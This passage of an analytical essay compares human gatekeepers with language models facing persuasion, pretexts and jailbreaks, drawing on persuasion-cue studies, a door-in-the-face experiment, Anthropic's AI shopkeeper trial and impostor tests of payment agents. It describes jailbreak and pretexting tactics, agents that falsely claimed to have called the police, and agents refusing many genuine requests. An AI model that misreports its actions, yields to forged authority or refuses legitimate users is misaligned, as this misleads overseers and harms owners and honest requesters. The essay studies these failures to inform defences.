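The 35.3% is not an estimate of how often these models help people make drugs. The researchers first tried out many substances, then chose from those that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This is a sensible way to detect the effect of a cue, but it also favours large gaps. Persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by

(0.513 / 0.487) ÷ (0.353 / 0.647) ≈ 1.9.

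If it had the same effect on the odds for a request that a model grants 1% of the time, the rate would rise only to about 1.9%. The commitment cue multiplied the odds by about 5.5, which would raise the same rate to about 5%. A cue may not have the same effect on the odds for a more dangerous request, but there is clearly no reason to expect a gap of 16 points everywhere.

Compliance also varied widely among the versions without a persuasion cue, from 19% to 57%, although they all asked for the same six substances. That spread is wider than the gap between the two versions of any pair. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the version without the commitment cue is just the question, with no story around it. If that example is typical, the models answered the plain question 47% of the time. The authority and unity pairs describe a scene in which someone approaches a chemistry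 student. Compliance was about 24% when that person was a stranger and 45% when it was the student's sister.

Inventing a sister therefore worked no better than asking the plain question. The unity gap is real, but it may have arisen because the stranger version lowered compliance rather than because the sister version raised it. Of the seven versions with a cue, only those for commitment, scarcity and social proof beat the plain question. In the scarcity and social proof pairs, the version without the cue beat it too.

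The authority cue was fictional too. Without claiming to be an expert, the user described an imaginary meeting in which either a stranger or Marie Curie, who died in 1934, asked the question. Anyone can type either version, so L is exactly 1 and the two requests are equivalent, yet the models treated them differently. The human cases rarely offer such a clean comparison, because a caller who says he is a doctor might be one.

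It is less clear that the 10-point gap measures deference to authority. The model was playing a chemistry student, and a novelist might also have the student answer Marie Curie more readily than a stranger. If the model was doing the same, it made the same mistake as in the film-scene example, where it wrote what suited the story and overlooked that the information would be just as usable in real life.

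The commitment pair has a different problem. The version with the cue began with an easier chemistry question, which the model answered, while the other version had no earlier exchange. Starting with an easier request is the foot-in-the-door technique, which Meincke and colleagues say works on people because they want to be consistent. But a model that has just written one recipe may write another because it tends to continue the pattern of a conversation.

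In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a single-author preprint, Jordan (2026) asked nine models for opinions that they often declined to give. Opening the conversation with a harmless factual question on the same topic made all nine less likely to give the opinion, by about 18 percentage points on average. For GPT-5 mini, in the same version that Meincke and colleagues used, the rate fell from 46% to 12%. In their study, the commitment cue had raised the model's rate of not refusing requests from 33% to 66%.

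Opinions and drug recipes are too different to compare directly, but the effect of an earlier exchange seems to depend on its content, since having one evidently doesn't by itself make models more compliant. Jordan's models had just stated neutral facts and then became less likely to take sides, while the models in the PNAS study had just explained how to make one substance and then explained another. Both results fit the idea that models continue what they have been doing. To test whether a model's own commitment adds anything, a researcher could compare the effect of its own earlier answer with that of an answer the model is told another assistant wrote.

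Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of the seven principles. Scarcity had the second-largest effect in the pilot but only the fifth-largest in the main study. Social proof rose from last to third, partly because the pilot model already complied 90% of the time without it. With 9,000 conversations for each version, the gaps have sampling errors of less than one point. But more conversations would not reduce the uncertainty due to wording, because the researchers tested each principle with one basic pair of wordings, and another pair might have given a very different result.

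The researchers also had to make their cues subtle. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they do the opposite of what the user wants, and "compliance rates plummet". One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". The 16-point gap therefore comes partly from cues designed to escape notice, and may overstate what an ordinary user would achieve with obvious flattery or a fake deadline.

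### Asking for less after a refusal

Jordan's main experiment included several stronger models and tested a different tactic, the door-in-the-face technique, in which a requester asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. In the original experiment on people, published in 1975, 50% granted the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a reliable but small effect on average.

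Jordan used 60 questions, which language models had helped write from a human-designed template. Each question asked the model to pick one institution of a given kind for criticism, and Jordan put it to every model ten times in each condition. The larger request was to rank every institution of that kind and declare the ranking objectively correct.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request | Gap, larger request first minus direct |
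|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 points |
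| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 points |

The gaps for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, but the other seven are statistically significant. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the opinion about equally often when asked directly, but the tactic shifted their rates in opposite directions. Haiku 4.5's rate also shifted in the opposite direction from those of Anthropic's larger models. Since Haiku was one of the three models in the PNAS study, its results there may be a poor guide to how Opus 5 would respond to the same cues.

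The models did not seem to recognize the tactic where it backfired, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned persuasion. Jordan suggests that a model tries to stay consistent with its own refusal, so the effect depends on how much that refusal covered. For example, a model that has declined to declare an objective ranking can still offer a personal opinion without contradicting itself.

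The opinions were harmless and a model arguably has no good reason to withhold them, so the rise for Opus 5 is not a safety failure. Jordan also tried the tactic on requests from public collections that researchers use to test refusals. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The tactic did not significantly increase compliance with these requests on any model, and compliance by Opus 5 fell by 13 points.

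Jordan then took 265 refused requests for usable material and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time. The two versions were not equivalent by the definition used here, because an explanation gives the user less than instructions. This suggests that models respond to what the user would receive and not only to how the request sounds. But the original requests were harmless or merely controversial, so the result doesn't show how well models make this distinction when the material is dangerous.

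In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that persuasion over several turns still overcame the refusals of four models in most attempts.

### Why persuasion might work on a model

In the books and online conversations that models are trained to predict, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce these habits. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model was more likely to follow an instruction when told that a survey of people supported it, but that citing a survey of AIs made no difference. We would expect this result if models learned the habits from writing about people.

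All nine models in Jordan's results presumably learned from similar human writing, yet a tactic that works on people helped with some models and backfired with others. This suggests that the training text cannot be the whole explanation. The differences probably come from the later training each developer gives its models.

That later training may also make models too agreeable, because developers use ratings from people who tend to reward polite and cooperative answers. In *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, Liu and Lin (2025) propose that models have "over-optimized social priors". They suggest that training a model to be helpful and to converse like a person also reinforces human weaknesses it learned from text, such as giving in to authority or peer pressure. On this view, some of the training meant to make models safe makes them easier to manipulate.

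Liu and Lin base this hypothesis mainly on how developers train models. To test it, researchers could give the same model matched pairs before and after this training and see whether the gap grows. Agreeableness also explains a high compliance rate better than it explains a gap, because an agreeable model should comply with the stranger as well as the sister. Praise had one of the smallest effects in the PNAS study, though it should work well on such a model.

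Among the versions without a cue, a plain question, a scene with a stranger and a message formatted for a computer program all asked for the same substances but got very different compliance rates. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training misses unfamiliar forms of a request, best explains this spread. Jordan cites research in which rephrasing requests changed refusals even though the content stayed the same. Jordan also cites research finding that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model might therefore represent a recipe as harmful and still supply it because the wording did not trigger a refusal.

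But unfamiliar wording alone does not explain why all seven cues raised compliance, since an odd phrase could just as easily lower it. If each cue had an even chance of raising or lowering compliance, all seven would raise it only one time in 128. The result is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because the researchers had adjusted some cues until the models no longer detected them.

These causes probably act together. Safety training may not settle whether a model complies with some forms of a request, and habits learned from human text may then tip the response toward compliance or refusal. This would also fit the researchers' choice of substances, since a cue should matter most when the model might do either.

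### An AI shopkeeper

Developers train models to refuse to explain how to make drugs, but nobody had specifically trained one to refuse customers discounts. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Anthropic's chat system.

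Employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius was easily persuaded about money, but it refused when the same employees asked for sensitive items or instructions for making harmful substances. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests such as discounts.

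Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase used newer models, better instructions and more tools. The developers made Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, and considered this one of the most useful changes. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

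The manager probably did little to reduce the discounts. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and credits for future purchases doubled, and these cost the shop money too. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses, which made the manager less useful as a check on Claudius. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which could have reduced the discounts even if Claudius had not improved.

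Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. While staff were voting on a name for the manager, one employee said that an entire part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius believed it. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that an employee had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

Anthropic next let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try. Joanna Stern's account of the three-week trial in late 2025, republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, describes several attempts that worked:

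| What the journalists did | What Claudius did |
|---|---|
| Spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 | Announced that everything would be free for a day |
| Claimed that it was breaking a company rule, which they had invented | Cut all prices to zero |
| Asked for a games console for "marketing purposes" | Bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away |
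| Forged company documents and board minutes that suspended the manager's powers | Passed the news to the manager, which accepted it, and made everything free again |

The vending-machine story is role play, since nobody could have mistaken it for evidence, but the invented rule and the forged minutes are pretexts. Claudius could have asked the people who ran the project about both, but it treated a customer's document as proof that the customer was entitled to free goods. The Defense Department made a similar mistake when it relied on correspondence from an invented police agency.

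The improved version of the shop, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had a manager, refused price cuts for a while before the forgery fooled it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulated messages had filled the model's working memory, so it lost track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than its public versions.

The trial can't give a compliance rate because Stern did not count the failed attempts. Nearly 70 journalists could approach Claudius as often as they liked, and one success was enough to make everything free. They also had nothing to lose, whereas an employee who forged board minutes to get free snacks from a human shopkeeper would risk being fired. Few human shopkeepers therefore face such determined customers.

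By June 2026, Andon Labs had AI agents running whole shops and cafés and hiring the staff. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. A fair test would expose human and AI shopkeepers to the same customers and the same tricks. The PNAS study doesn't make this comparison either, since its only human participants rated the models' answers.

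Clear rules seem to help. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, researchers gave four older models instructions from people who wanted them to cheat when reporting a die roll. Without any special persuasion, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests and the other three models with 98%. Compliance fell when the researchers added a message against dishonesty. Anthropic likewise found that better instructions made Claudius less likely to give unwise discounts.

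### Assistants that meet impostors

More is at stake with a personal assistant that can send its owner's money than with a snack shop. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in this role, using simulations where impostors tried to obtain money or private information. On 160 tasks in Chinese, the impostors succeeded 17% of the time against GPT-6 and 84% against Qwen3-8B, the small open model that Han, Fujimoto and colleagues used in their jailbreak work. The rates for the other nine models were in between.

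Impostors had their lowest success rate against GPT-6, at 17%, but that was 27 tasks, only two fewer than against the older GPT-5.4. GPT-6 was tested only on the Chinese tasks, and language made a large difference for other models. Against GPT-5.4, impostors succeeded in 18% of the Chinese tasks and 43% of the English ones. These rates also depend on how hard the researchers made the tasks, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses in ordinary use.

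The models that resisted best did so with little checking. GPT-6 verified only 14% of the suspicious claims it could have, and none of the 11 models verified as many as a third. He et al. conclude that GPT-6 relied on general caution instead. Some agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police.

Caution can also make agents refuse people they should help, so He and colleagues tested the agents with genuine requests from real contacts. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. When the researchers added safety instructions, impostors fooled it in only one of the 160 Chinese tasks, but it refused 55% of the genuine requests. A version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to verify claims refused only 5% of genuine requests, but impostors still fooled it 39% of the time.

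Agents also tended to judge each payment separately. Some sent a trivial sum and then a much larger one without considering the total. This resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, but the model may just have failed to keep track of the total, rather than tried to be consistent with its first payment.

Impostors succeeded much more often when the agents had no independent way to check a story. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a related set of tests, likewise found that five of seven models did worse when impostors knew more about the owner and verification was limited. It also suggests that checking a false story can increase an agent's trust in it if the attacker controls the channel used for checking. In He and colleagues' tests, some agents contacted a family member before paying. An accomplice who had taken over that channel confirmed the story, and the agents went ahead with more confidence.

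## Where the human and machine cases match and where they differ

Human gatekeepers and language models both change their answers when a requester adds the right cue. In the table, "no control" marks a case where nobody made the same request without the cue, so we don't know how many gatekeepers would have granted it anyway.

| Case | What the requester wanted | Cue | Evidence in the cue | Granted without cue | Granted with cue |
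|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling's nurses | A double dose for a patient | Title of doctor, urgency | Almost none | No control | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Restaurant managers, WHAS11 | A search of an employee | Claim to be a policeman, small steps | Almost none, later against the caller | No control | At least 70 times, failures unknown |
| Householders, Freedman and Fraser | A large sign on the lawn | Earlier petition for another cause | None | 17% | 47% |
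| Doctors, Fischer and colleagues | Oxycodone for back pain | Naming the drug | Some | 1% | 20% |
| Doctors, Kravitz and colleagues | An antidepressant for a passing low mood | Naming a brand | A little | 10% | 55% |
| Ugandan pharmacies, Kamba and colleagues | Pethidine | An invalid prescription | Very little | 19% | 37% |
| Clorox's help desk, as Clorox alleges | Passwords | Claim to be an employee | Almost none | No control | In at least three calls, failures unknown |
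| Phone carriers, Lee and colleagues | Control of a phone number | Claim to be the customer, often with answers an outsider could arrange | Almost none | No control | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| XZ's maintainer | A share of control | Useful work, complaints from strangers | Some, from the work | No control | Once |
| Language models, Meincke and colleagues | Help in making a drug | Marie Curie asks instead of a stranger | None | 25% | 35% |
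| Same models | Same | A sister asks instead of a stranger | None | 23% | 45% |
| Same models | Same | The model has answered an easier question | None | 47% | 83% |

The cases without a control, which include the most alarming ones, show that nurses, managers and phone company agents can make serious mistakes, but not which part of the story persuaded them.

The other rows start from very different rates, so comparing odds is fairer than comparing gaps. The irrelevant petition multiplied the odds that a householder would accept the sign by 4.5, and the invalid prescription multiplied the odds of a sale by 2.6. For the language models, the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 with Marie Curie, 2.7 with the sister and 5.5 with the easier question. In these studies, people responded about as strongly as models to cues that carried little or no evidence.

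This doesn't show that people and models are equally easy to persuade, because none of these studies gave people and models the same job and the same requests. Freedman and Fraser's effect was larger than most later ones, and Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with. Accepting an ugly sign is also a much smaller matter than explaining how to make an opioid.

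### When a changed answer is rational

Changing an answer because of a cue can be sensible. Let q be the probability that a requester is an impostor, H the harm of granting an impostor's request, and R the harm of refusing an honest one. If the gatekeeper can only grant or refuse, granting does less harm on average when

q × H < (1 − q) × R.

A cue can justify a different answer by changing any of these quantities. A clean record in a prescription database lowers q, and a smaller supply of tablets lowers H. A real emergency raises R, but a caller's unchecked claim of one raises it only to the extent that such claims tend to be true.

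The petition for California's beauty and the imaginary sister changed none of the three, since any user can invent a sister in a prompt. A cue with a ratio L close to 1 moves q only slightly, so it can rationally change a gatekeeper's answer only if the gatekeeper was almost exactly undecided. It is unlikely that nearly a third of the householders were that close to undecided, though one might have been.

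Gatekeepers can often check a story before they decide, and their suspicion may show up first in what they check. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, the 23 doctors who suspected drug-seeking were about as likely as the other 169 to prescribe a narcotic. But 7 of the 23 (30%) wanted to ask about a history of substance abuse, compared with 18 of the 169 (11%).

### A caller who is almost certainly genuine

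Checking a help desk caller's identity matters even when the caller is very probably honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reset call in 2,000 comes from an impostor. Genuine callers pass the security questions 95% of the time, and impostors, who have done their research, pass 70%.

Out of 20,000 calls, 10 come from impostors, and 7 of those pass. Of the 19,990 genuine callers, about 18,990 pass. The probability that a caller who passes is an impostor is therefore

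7 / (7 + 18,990) ≈ 0.00037, or about 0.037%.

The agent is right to believe this caller, who is genuine in more than 99.9% of cases. But if letting in an impostor leads to a breach that costs $10 million, the expected loss from resetting the password is

0.00037 × $10,000,000 ≈ $3,700.

A call-back takes a few minutes of two people's time. If that time costs $20 and the call-back stops nine impostors in ten, it saves about $3,300 a call on average, before subtracting the $20. The agent can be right to believe the caller and wrong to comply, because belief depends on how likely the story is to be true, while the decision also depends on what happens if it is false.

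The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss. If only one in 100 impostors who get a password causes a $10 million breach, the expected loss falls to $37 and the call-back barely pays for itself. Clorox is seeking far more than $10 million, with punitive damages on top of its claimed losses, according to The Record, but the claim is disputed and the attack was unusually costly.

The questions do very little to separate impostors from real employees. The chance that the caller was an impostor was 0.05% before any questions and 0.037% after correct answers. About 99.7% of callers who fail are genuine, so an agent who treated every failure as an attack would wrongly accuse hundreds of employees for each impostor caught.

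The assumption that 95% of genuine callers pass may also be too high. Lee and colleagues cite research at Google in which English-speaking users answered their own security questions correctly only about 60% of the time. Some had given false answers that would be harder to guess, then forgotten them. If employees passed 60% of the time and prepared impostors 70%, L would be 0.86, and a correct answer would be slight evidence that the caller was an impostor.

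The calculation also changes how we should judge a gatekeeper who believed a lie. The agent's judgement of the caller was reasonable, and the mistake was not calling back. An employer who blames gullibility may instead train agents to spot liars. Hofling's nurses also had good reason to think that Dr Smith was a doctor. Their mistake was preparing a dose that was unsafe whoever ordered it.

### False belief and open fiction

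A pretext works by making somebody believe something false. The restaurant managers thought they were speaking to a policeman, and the Co-op's agent thought the caller was a colleague. Many role-play jailbreaks deceive nobody, because the user openly proposes a story or a game. A customer could not get opioids from a pharmacist by suggesting that they pretend to be doctor and patient.

The main weakness in comparing role-play jailbreaks to pretexting is that role-play doesn't deceive the target about who is asking. Deference to authority may explain why a nurse obeys a caller she takes for a doctor, but nobody reading the scene with Marie Curie would think that Curie was asking for the recipe. The remedies also differ, because calling back exposes a caller's false identity, while a game makes no claim that anyone could check.

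The objection doesn't apply to users who falsely claim to be nurses, or to the journalists who forged board minutes to deceive Anthropic's AI shopkeeper. These cases closely match the human ones because the gatekeeper is told something false that would matter if it were true.

A chatbot also usually can't check users' claims. Pharmacists and impostors can both type "I am a pharmacist", and the chatbot can't ring the pharmacy. The practical difference between a claimed role and a fictional one is therefore smaller for a chatbot than for a person with a telephone. Some difference remains, because some people who would happily write a story would hesitate to lie about their profession. This applies less to AI agents with access to e-mail or a database. In tests by He and colleagues, such agents had ways to check suspicious claims but used them less than a third of the time.

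An important difference between the human and machine cases is what the gatekeeper hands over. A pharmacist controls tablets, and a customer playing a game with the pharmacist gets none unless the pharmacist stops playing and opens the cupboard. A language model controls information, which works just as well after someone copies it out of a story. If a character explains how to make a drug, with quantities and temperatures, the reader has the recipe. Asking a model for the recipe in a story can therefore be equivalent to asking for it plainly, although a pharmacist would almost never treat a game as a reason to dispense.

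But a film scene can show that a character is a skilled chemist without giving a procedure that works, and leaving the procedure out often serves the writer better. A model can therefore write the scene without it. This resembles the doctor's three-day supply, and it is better than refusing all fiction about crime.

Some of the human cases don't depend on false belief either. The petition and the empty reason at the photocopier gave people no false beliefs and no new information, but those people had no duty to refuse.

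The comparison works best for false claims to a profession or identity, which a sensible person might have believed, and worst for open fiction. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription can say that the form looked genuine, but there is no similar excuse when a model gives a usable recipe for something dangerous as part of an obvious game. Critics are right that a human would have seen through the game, but this doesn't show that the same person would have seen through a good lie.

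### Memory, accountability and colleagues

Human gatekeepers remember requesters, so Kamba and colleagues used a different client for each visit. For *Rural community pharmacist willingness to dispense Suboxone®*, three trained callers each phoned the same 15 pharmacies in South-Central Appalachia to ask about buprenorphine. One posed simply as a new patient, one as a patient from another state, and one as a patient who also wanted syringes.

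If a chatbot keeps no memory between conversations, a user can start again a minute after a refusal, and nothing in the new conversation shows that the first one happened. A large call centre can have the same problem if its agents don't record failed attempts. Both can keep a shared record of refusals, but this reduces privacy and risks letting one mistaken refusal count against an honest person later.

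Within one conversation, memory can help the requester. The model's answer to an easier chemistry question stays in the text it uses to produce its next answer. Similarly, a manager who has already searched an employee can't start the call over.

People also face consequences for their decisions. A pharmacist can lose a licence, and Summers lost her job and was convicted of a crime. Fear of blame can make people careful, but it can also lead them to say yes when they shouldn't, as when nurses worried about annoying a doctor. A model has no licence or wages to lose. Its developer can change it after a failure, which may do more good than punishing an employee, but only if somebody notices the failure and the developer has a reason to act.

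According to Acree, the jury in Ogborn's case divided responsibility for the damages equally between McDonald's and the unknown caller, but the trial court ordered McDonald's to pay the whole amount. McDonald's had known about the earlier hoaxes, and a developer that learns of a jailbreak likewise has a warning that doesn't appear in any single conversation.

The requester also usually risks less when the gatekeeper is a model. A person who presents a forged prescription has to show their face and may have to deal with the police. Someone who gives a chatbot a false profession usually risks only a refusal and perhaps the loss of an account, so we expect models to receive more attempts than human gatekeepers do.

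A human gatekeeper can check a request with a colleague who hasn't heard the story that came with it. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could ask each other about the dose, and a stranger warned the maintainer of myNetwork. A chatbot normally answers alone and within seconds. A developer can have a second model review the answer, but the AI shop's manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and approved most requests for leniency.

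Showing the reviewing model only the answer, without the persuasion that led to it, might help it recognize a dangerous recipe, whoever had supposedly asked for it. But the reviewer would also lose legitimate context. A question about a fatal dose means something different when a child has swallowed tablets than when the user has threatened somebody.

### Repeated attempts

As with repeated calls to a help desk, small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

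1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Even a much lower success rate is a problem if attempts take little effort. With a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a user can automate those attempts on a model.

The hoax caller seems to have rung dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, according to *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009), a post on the legal blog Overlawyered. If he made 30 calls for every success, managers would have refused him about 97% of the time, yet some 2,100 calls would still have led to at least 70 searches. Public accounts of the case would therefore look much the same whether managers were easy or very hard to fool.

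Attempts on people are rarely independent. If two agents in ten always grant a request and the other eight never do, calling one agent ten times works no better than calling once. If ten callers each reach an agent at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is the full 89%. Repetition also gives people evidence, so a pharmacist has more reason to be suspicious after a customer's third excuse than after the first.

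In some pharmacy studies, the client shows this persistence within a single visit. In *Over-the-counter sale of antibiotics during COVID-19 outbreak by community pharmacies*, a study in Saudi Arabia, the client answered each refusal with another demand. He claimed to be a pharmacy student, then promised to bring a prescription later, then asked for a different antibiotic. These demands aren't independent attempts, because the pharmacist has heard the earlier ones.

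The formula fits a model better because the attempts are independent, as long as the prompt and the model stay the same and nothing carries over. Developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random, so the same wording can succeed on the fourth attempt after failing on the first three. Meincke and colleagues ran each version of a request 500 times in separate conversations, and the same model complied in some and refused in others.

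Copies of a model also share their weaknesses. Every copy runs on the same numbers, set during training, so a prompt that works 66% of the time on one copy works about 66% of the time on all of them. Someone who finds such a prompt can publish it, and others can use it the same day. An impostor who persuades one help-desk agent has learned something useful, but the next agent may be more experienced, less tired or in a worse mood.

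The contrast is less sharp when people share procedures and workplace habits, which can make them behave much like copies of one another. All ten T-Mobile agents who took calls from Lee and colleagues accepted the same weak evidence. In the Clorox case, Benzinga reports that the hacker got credentials without a check several times on 11 August 2023, and Clorox says its recordings confirm this.

Models can also vary in how they respond to the same tactic, as people do. The tactic that worked on Claude Opus 5 in Jordan's experiment backfired with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using two unrelated models as gatekeepers might therefore catch some attacks that would fool only one of them, although all three models in the study by Meincke and colleagues moved in the same direction.

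When all copies of a model share a weakness, the developer can correct it in every copy with one update. Employers cannot do this with staff, as the hospital training that reduced failures by only 1.7 points suggests. But an update that blocks one wording may still let a similar one through, and every copy stays exposed until the developer learns of the problem.

### What people do under pressure

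If we use a human response as the standard for a model, we have to specify which response we mean. In Hofling's experiment, 5% of the nurses who were telephoned refused the order, 94% of the people asked about the same order on paper said they would refuse, and the hospital's rules required everyone to refuse. A model that refused half of such orders would do much better than the telephoned nurses, much worse than the people asked on paper said they would do, and would still break the hospital's rules half the time.

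One reason to measure models against people's actual behaviour is that it can be observed. People overestimate how often they would refuse, so a standard based on their predictions may be higher than any workplace has ever met. A company deciding whether to replace its help desk with an AI agent also needs to know how often its current staff reset passwords for impostors, because it is choosing between the agent and those staff, not a perfect gatekeeper.

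Research on image recognition shows how easily comparisons between people and machines become unfair. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that a difference in scores may reflect the limits each worked under rather than a difference in ability. He recommends giving them similar limits where possible. For gatekeepers, that would mean giving both the same information about the requester and the same chance to check it, and allowing the same number of attempts to persuade them. The comparison would be unfair if a model faced a hundred attempts and a pharmacist only one, or if only the pharmacist could telephone the doctor.

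Even a fair measurement would not produce a single rate of human compliance, since most of the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study refused to give an overdose and almost none in Hofling's refused. A developer could compare its model with whichever figure made the model look best.

Common behaviour can also be wrong. *Sale of WHO AWaRe groups antibiotics without a prescription in Pakistan* reports visits by simulated clients to 353 pharmacies and medical stores. At 82.7% of them, staff supplied an antibiotic without asking for a prescription or a reason. Another 14.2% did so after asking about the illness, and only 3.1% refused throughout. In 41 of the visits, the clients asked for linezolid, which doctors are supposed to reserve for infections that resist other drugs. A model that refused 3.1% of such requests would match human behaviour, but anyone worried about antibiotic resistance would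 consider that rate inadequate.

Pressure explains some human failures and can excuse them. It is a weaker excuse for a model, which doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or fear a difficult colleague. A failure rate that is tolerable in one person can also do far more harm in a system that receives many more requests. At a 5% failure rate, a model that gets 10,000 harmful requests a day would grant 500 of them.

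### What people judge on calm reflection

A standard based on reflection depends on what people would think of the request if they had time and nothing to fear. Philosophers have long used this kind of idealised judgement to define good moral judgement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set aside opinions formed in fear or distress, or by people with something to gain, because those conditions tend to distort judgement. The 31 nurses in Hofling's study who said they would refuse were closer to the conditions Rawls required than the nurses who had Dr Smith on the phone.

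This standard focuses on what the refusal is for. A person who reads the Marie Curie prompt at leisure can check whether the answer contains a usable recipe and ignore who supposedly wanted it. The standard also fits how researchers usually score jailbreaks, since the prompt is not trying to persuade the people who rate the answers.

The standard's weakness is that its judge may know too much. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) describes an observer who knows every non-moral fact. Such an observer would always know when a caller was an impostor, so the standard would condemn every mistaken reset, even one made after the best possible check. A useful standard should give the judge calm and time, but only the evidence the gatekeeper had or could have obtained.

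Refusing can also be easier on a questionnaire than in practice, because the nurse has no doctor to answer to and no patient waiting in pain. People who judge a model's answers afterwards may likewise focus on the harmful request in front of them and forget the many honest people who ask similar questions. They should judge a mix of requests that includes genuine ones in realistic proportions.

Calm judges can also disagree. In a study by Fischer and colleagues, doctors who had time to explain their decisions gave much the same reasons for prescribing a narcotic as for withholding it. When careful people split evenly over a request, a model's refusal isn't wrong merely because half of them would have complied. A vote can settle how to label the case, but it would hide the uncertainty.

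The right action for a calm person may be the wrong one for someone under pressure. The philosopher Michael Smith, in *Internal Reasons* (1995), describes a squash player who has lost and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A calm version of him would shake hands, but would advise the angry one to leave the court. Similarly, a calm manager might ask the supposed policeman sensible questions, but she would advise her flustered self to hang up and call the police station. On Smith's distinction, the better question is what a calm person would *advise* the gatekeeper to do, given the gatekeeper's actual weaknesses. For a model that loses track of its rules in long conversations, the advice might be to require a fresh review before any important decision.

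### What an institution's procedure requires

The good advice people give themselves in advance is often a procedure. Under the manual that McDonald's quoted to ABC News, managers who hear such a demand should try to get the caller's name and number, then call the local police at once. A manager who followed this procedure would not have needed to decide whether the caller sounded like a policeman.

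Procedures are a promising standard for models that do an institution's work. An institution can see thousands of calls and estimate the losses, as in the reset example, while a single agent rarely meets an impostor. It can also set the same rule for every gatekeeper and check the records afterwards. If an AI agent resets a password without the required call-back, the institution can count this as a failure without guessing what a hypothetical person would have believed.

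But institutions can choose bad procedures, as the large phone carriers and the Co-op did. A model that followed such a procedure perfectly would repeat the error on every call.

Gatekeepers may also have a written procedure that they don't follow. A sentence in a manual evidently did not prevent further successful hoaxes, but Acree found evidence that proper training or warnings would have. Similarly, a developer can publish a rule that its model often breaks when a user mentions a sister in the prompt. Researchers have to test whether a gatekeeper follows the procedure and include honest requesters in the test. The buprenorphine callers did this by asking whether pharmacies would fill a new patient's prescription.

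This standard is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A help desk handles a few kinds of request, and its managers can write a rule for each. A chatbot may receive a chemistry question, a plot for a novel and a worried parent's query, and often no employer's procedure covers any of them. The developer can write broad rules, but it also earns money when people find the model helpful, and it doesn't bear all the harm from a wrong answer.

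Somebody therefore has to reflect calmly on whether the rules are good and observe whether they work on real requests. An institution can settle most of this in advance for a password reset. It can also forbid a film scene about a swindler from including a script that a real swindler could use, but deciding whether a particular page of dialogue amounts to one still takes judgement.
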